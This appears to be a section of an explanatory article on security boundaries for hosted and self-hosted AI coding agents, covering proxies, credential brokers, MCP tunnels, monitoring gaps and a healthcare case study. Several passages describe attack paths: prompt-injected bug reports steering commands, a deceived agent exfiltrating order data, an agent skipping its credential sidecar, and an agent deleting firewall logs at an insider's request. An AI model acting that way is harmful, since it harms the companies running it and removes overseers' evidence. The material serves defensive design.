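Problems with proxy settings can be hard to diagnose. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user found that packages downloaded during setup, but the agent couldn't reach an approved address. The connection still failed after the user explicitly set Node.js to use the proxy. The thread doesn't establish whether the user's settings or OpenAI's service caused the failure.

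When an agent can't use live keys, people have to run the tests that need them. In another forum thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer asks how Codex can test Python code that calls outside AI services, since secrets are available only during setup. Another user has Codex run only unit tests, which don't call outside services. Codex also writes the integration tests, which do call them, and the user runs those afterwards. That user considers the arrangement an improvement. The first developer is disappointed that Codex can't run the code it writes, and considers giving it keys made only for Codex and cancelling them later.

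With this division, the agent could finish the checkout repair without fixing the bug. If the fault appears only when the payment service replies, the unit tests may still pass, and the employee learns of the bug only after the agent has finished. Claude Code's network secrets avoid this problem.

### Fewer approval prompts

The restrictions also save work by reducing approval prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its employees saw 84% fewer prompts when using Claude Code's local sandbox, but it doesn't explain how it measured this.

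A hosted runtime should also reduce permission prompts, but failed or more expensive runs may offset part of that benefit. When a command in the local sandbox needs an unapproved domain, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow it. A hosted agent usually gets a refusal and has to find another way or fail.

As a rough calculation, suppose a job would have needed 20 approvals at 15 seconds each. An 84% cut in approvals would save about four minutes per job, or seven hours over 100 jobs. About seven of those 100 jobs would fail because of the restrictions, based on the average loss Boundary-Bench found on tasks that remained possible. If an employee needed an hour to finish each failed job, that work would use up all the time saved.

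The balance is probably better for a hosted agent with administrator rights and a suitable allowlist, since it would avoid much of that loss. Prompts also delay work for longer than it takes someone to read them, because the agent does nothing while it waits for an answer. But auto mode, now Claude Code's default, already handles many of the decisions that once needed a prompt. Anthropic's 84% figure predates that change and doesn't show how many more prompts a boundary removes when auto mode is on.

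## Who operates the boundary

In a hosted runtime, the provider holds the keys and network rules that are kept away from the agent. For the checkout job, Anthropic or OpenAI would hold a copy of the shop's code and run the proxy that controls which sites the agent can reach. Anthropic would also store the payment key. The shop chooses the settings but can't inspect the systems that apply them.

A company that wants to depend less on the provider can run some of the parts itself. It can supply the sandbox and leave the harness with the provider, as Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API both allow. It can also keep the agent with the provider but connect it to private tools through a tunnel, or it can run everything except the model.

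| Part | Fully hosted | Customer's sandbox | Tunnel to private tools | Customer-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Sandbox | Provider | Customer, or a sandbox company it hires | Provider or customer | Customer |
| Outbound proxy | Provider, with rules the customer chooses | Customer | Whoever runs the sandbox, but tunnelled tool calls don't use it | Customer |
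| Credential store | Provider | Customer, for requests from the sandbox | Usually the provider for tool logins, and the customer for the tunnel's own keys | Customer |

### What a hosted customer accepts

A fault in a provider's proxy or vault could expose many customers at once, and they might not learn of it until the provider announced it. OpenAI said that the July break-in at Hugging Face hadn't affected its customers' data, but those customers had little other evidence to judge by. The provider can also change the boundary, as Anthropic seems to have done by dropping its limit on the branches an agent can push to.

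Some companies use *customer-managed encryption keys* to restrict a provider's access to their stored data. The provider encrypts the data with a key that the customer controls and can withdraw to cut off access. But Anthropic doesn't let organisations that use such keys save network secrets in Claude Code, a feature that hides API keys from the agent. Their developers may instead put an API key in an environment variable, where the agent can read it.

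Requests with a network secret leave from Anthropic's network, so they couldn't reach a test payment service inside the shop's own network. The shop would have to expose the service to the internet, build a tunnel or host the sandbox itself. In *Cloud agents*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Cursor, a business customer describes a similar problem, with many projects that need internal package managers and APIs to build and run. The customer calls a VPN tunnel unrealistic and complains that Cursor's self-hosted agents seem to leave it responsible for git credentials and setup. This is only one complaint, but customers of Anthropic and OpenAI face much the same choice.

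### Setting network rules for a whole company

A security team usually wants to set network rules once for everyone. GitHub added this option for Copilot's cloud agent (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). An organisation's administrators can turn the firewall and the recommended allowlist on or off for every repository, and add allowlist entries that apply to all of them. They can also stop repository administrators from adding their own entries. By default, each repository's administrators still make these choices, so a company must change the settings to get central control.

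Each Claude Code environment has its own allowlist, and Anthropic offers no way to apply one list to all of them. An Owner can share an environment that has the approved list, but members can also create personal environments with broader access. A developer whose build fails in the shared environment could switch to a personal one with full internet access.

A company can close this gap by hosting the sessions itself. According to Anthropic, an Owner can hide Anthropic's hosted environments from everyone in the organisation, so that only the company's own appear in the menu. The company's firewall then applies to every cloud session. GitHub's central list takes far less work to set up, but Copilot's firewall still covers only Bash commands.

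### The provider's harness and the customer's sandbox

In OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer runs a program called an executor on a laptop, in a container or in a remote sandbox. The executor opens a connection to OpenAI, runs the commands that OpenAI's harness sends over it, and returns the results. Managed Agents has a similar program called a worker, which needs only outbound HTTPS, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*.

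Both companies emphasise that the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections, which removes one way for an outsider to attack its network. But the commands still come from outside and run on the customer's machines. Anyone who controlled the provider's harness could run commands there, and a hostile bug report could influence which commands the model issues. Code that escapes a self-hosted sandbox may reach the customer's internal systems instead of the provider's servers.

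Self-hosting also doesn't keep everything from the provider, because the harness needs the result of each command. If Claude prints a source file while investigating the checkout bug, the contents of that file go to Anthropic. Anthropic says in its announcement for Managed Agents that files and repositories don't leave the customer's infrastructure, which is true of the repository as a whole but not of what a command prints.

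Claude Code's *self-hosted environments* put the harness on the customer's machine as well. Anthropic still queues the sessions and stores their transcripts, so a developer can resume a session from another device. Customers can have Amazon or Google run the model instead of Anthropic, but Anthropic says it still receives the conversation, including tool results. The feature isn't available to organisations with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their content.

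A customer can also hire another company to run the sandbox. Anthropic supports Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel, among others. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the customer doesn't have to build a credential broker. But the customer then has to trust both Vercel and Anthropic.

### Reaching private tools through a tunnel

A tunnel lets a hosted agent use a tool inside the company's network without moving the sandbox there. Suppose the shop has an internal order database behind an MCP server and wants Claude to look up a failed order. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* and Anthropic's *Architecture and components* describe the path of the request:

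1. A program called `cloudflared`, inside the shop's network, opens a connection to Cloudflare and keeps it open.
2. Claude asks for the order, and Anthropic's servers send the request to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare passes the request over the open connection to `cloudflared`, which hands it to a proxy on the shop's side.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the database server's address is in an allowed range and forwards the request to it.
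5. The server checks the caller's credential and sends the order back along the same path.

Cloudflare can't read the request or the reply, because a layer of encryption runs from Anthropic to the shop's proxy. It can see the address of the machine running `cloudflared`, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of traffic. Anthropic can read everything, since it needs the result for the model's context.

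The tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP server, so the shop has to require a login on the server itself. Without one, the server will answer any request that comes through the tunnel. The server should also limit which orders a caller can read. Otherwise a deceived agent could fetch the whole order history and look for an approved host that would forward it.

MCP tunnels are a research preview. Anthropic doesn't commit to keeping them running and can withdraw them at any time. Cloudflare doesn't guarantee the connection either. The shop could use a tunnel to investigate bugs, but urgent repairs shouldn't depend on one.

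In OpenAI's version, described in *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a program in the customer's network polls OpenAI for waiting requests. The tunnel normally allows 600 requests a minute from each calling application, and each request has 120 seconds to finish, including time in the queue. The tunnel can also give agents access to ordinary web services inside the customer's network. The customer lists the services and the permitted HTTP methods, and the agent can't name any other host. This list is much narrower than an allowlist entry such as `*.amazonaws.com`.

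A company that runs its own MCP server behind a tunnel also decides when that server changes. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change it after a company has approved it, whereas a company can read a local tool's code and pin its version.

### What the company's own monitoring can see

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on their computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack, such as a script that reads saved passwords and then contacts an unfamiliar server. Security teams that evaluated Cowork found that their EDR software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine to protect the laptop, but the EDR software detects that virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it.

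Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards in a standard format, but concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring". Logs can help an investigator reconstruct a theft that live monitoring of the process might have stopped.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there. Security software on the laptop can now examine them like any other program, but the virtual machine no longer confines them.

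In a fully hosted runtime, the company's EDR software isn't on the machine. Customers of Claude Code's cloud sessions don't get a command line on the virtual machine, because Claude runs every command for them. They can read the session's transcript, but they depend on Anthropic to detect an attack on the machine itself. An advantage of self-hosting is that the company can run its usual monitoring around the sandbox.

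Logs of hosted tools may also have gaps. OpenAI records when someone creates, changes or deletes a tunnel, but its compliance log for ChatGPT doesn't record each request sent through the tunnel. When ChatGPT uses an app through the tunnel, OpenAI logs that use separately. A company that wants a complete record of agents' requests to its private server should log them on that server.

Anthropic signs the commits Claude makes in hosted sessions and offers the same signing to companies that host their own sessions. GitHub can check the signature against a key Anthropic publishes, so a reviewer can tell that a commit came from a Claude session and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature doesn't show whether the employee or the bug report prompted the change, and it doesn't alert anyone while the session is running.

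### What self-hosting requires

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends the hosted service for most enterprises and tells the rest to assign engineers to set up and maintain a self-hosted one. Anthropic sells the hosted service, but the length of its self-hosting instructions supports the advice.

The customer has to provide the isolation. Anthropic recommends that the customer run each Claude Code session in a fresh container or virtual machine and destroy it afterwards. Yet its sample configurations for Kubernetes and Docker Compose let one container run four sessions at once. Those sessions all have the same owner, which normally keeps one employee's code separate from another's. However, sessions that start in a Slack channel belong to the shared Slack agent, so if a company copied the sample unchanged, people in that channel could share a container.

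The customer also has to filter the network traffic, and Anthropic states that its product "can't verify or enforce" this. In addition to a rule at the edge of the company's network, the customer has to block the address of the cloud provider's metadata service in the container. That service can return the host's credentials, and the edge rule doesn't catch requests to it.

Self-hosted Claude Code environments don't support network secrets, so customers have to build their own credential broker or issue short-lived keys for each session. OpenAI likewise advises customers with their own sandboxes to send requests through a proxy they configure to add credentials. Customers can use Anthropic's git proxy for GitHub, but only if all of a session's repositories are on github.com.

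Self-hosting can put a new credential within the agent's reach. If a company keeps a fixed set of machines running for Claude Code, each one holds an *environment secret* that code in any session can read. Someone who stole this secret could register their own machine and receive colleagues' sessions. Anthropic's alternative is to start machines on demand. A separate program that never runs the agent's code keeps the secret and gives each machine a single-use work order.

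Managed Agents has a comparable key, which lets a worker collect tasks and send back results. Anthropic's *Security model* for self-hosted sandboxes makes the customer responsible for protecting this key and revoking it after a leak, because Anthropic can notice unusual use but can't tell whether the key was stolen. Someone with a stolen key might be able to collect another user's task and return false test results. Anthropic suggests separate workspaces and environments for users who shouldn't have access to one another's work.

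Any member of the organisation can start a session in any of its self-hosted Claude Code environments. If an Owner connects Slack channels to an environment, everyone in the Slack workspace can also start sessions there by default, even without a Claude account. The organisation should therefore limit the data and credentials on those machines to what all these people are allowed to read.

Some of the safety checks also need configuring. Claude Code can scan a repository's settings for dangerous entries, such as one that turns off its sandbox. When it finds one, it logs a warning by default and starts the session anyway. The company has to choose the stricter mode to stop such sessions.

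### A healthcare company's own agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents itself, using the open-source OpenClaw software on machines rented from Google. The agents use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so the company still depends on two cloud providers.

The design uses gVisor to isolate each agent and gives it a *sidecar*, a second container that acts as its credential broker. Each kind of agent has a short allowlist. Research agents can reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents can reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Another layer labels outside text as untrusted, but Maiti considers this the weakest part because it relies on the model to follow instructions.

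By Maiti's figures, isolation slows these agents only slightly. gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. It also makes reading files 20% to 40% slower, which matters little for this work but could matter more for an agent that compiles large programs.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found credentials stored on some of the company's machines, which this design is meant to prevent. One agent's machine had 12 credentials in a file that the command line loads at startup. Two machines had a file of stored credentials that any program on them could read, and another had an exposed Amazon key. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day, and six of the nine machines had no significant problems. A company that takes over key handling from a provider has to catch ordinary mistakes like these itself.

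The evidence for the design is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Maiti's abstract presents the four layers as deployed, but the paper later calls them the "current migration target". The newest machines it describes still stored credentials in files and had no per-agent allowlists. The paper reports a 90-day deployment, but its dated machine versions cover only five weeks. Maiti says the design directly mitigates nine of eleven patterns from an earlier study of attacks on OpenClaw agents, but the paper's table supports only eight. Maiti bases this count on a comparison with the design and does not report running the attacks against the finished system.

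The allowlists also have the weakness that caused the Cowork theft. Kubernetes, the software that manages these containers, normally gives an agent and its sidecar one shared network connection, and Maiti's network rules apply to both. The agent could therefore skip the sidecar and contact Anthropic directly with an attacker's key. An operations agent could similarly use an attacker's Telegram account. This follows from the published design, but nobody has reported testing it.

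The company used another AI agent, called Tony, for the audit. Tony can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who deceived it could reach the whole fleet. Tony's allowlist also includes Google's metadata service, which Anthropic tells customers to block. The company records Tony's actions in a log that Tony can't alter. Maiti recognises that the log doesn't remove the risk, and suggests using ordinary scanning software or separating the program that finds problems from the one that fixes them.

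### Advice from government agencies

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

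Letting an agent repair a shop's checkout code using a test key and made-up orders might meet that standard, depending on how sensitive the shop considers its code. Giving the agent a live key that can issue refunds would not meet it, and letting an agent read patient records clearly wouldn't either, even if the hospital or its supplier controlled a well-built boundary.

The agencies recommend isolating agents and denying them write access to logs. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the evidence. A hosted runtime makes such deletion harder if the provider keeps the session record outside the sandbox, as Managed Agents does. A company that hosts its own sandbox has to send its logs somewhere the agent can't change them.

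They also advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and warn that tools may act where the operator isn't monitoring. How far customers of a hosted service can follow this advice depends on the provider's logs. Before choosing a service, the shop should ask which events it can export, how quickly they arrive and whether they include calls to outside tools.
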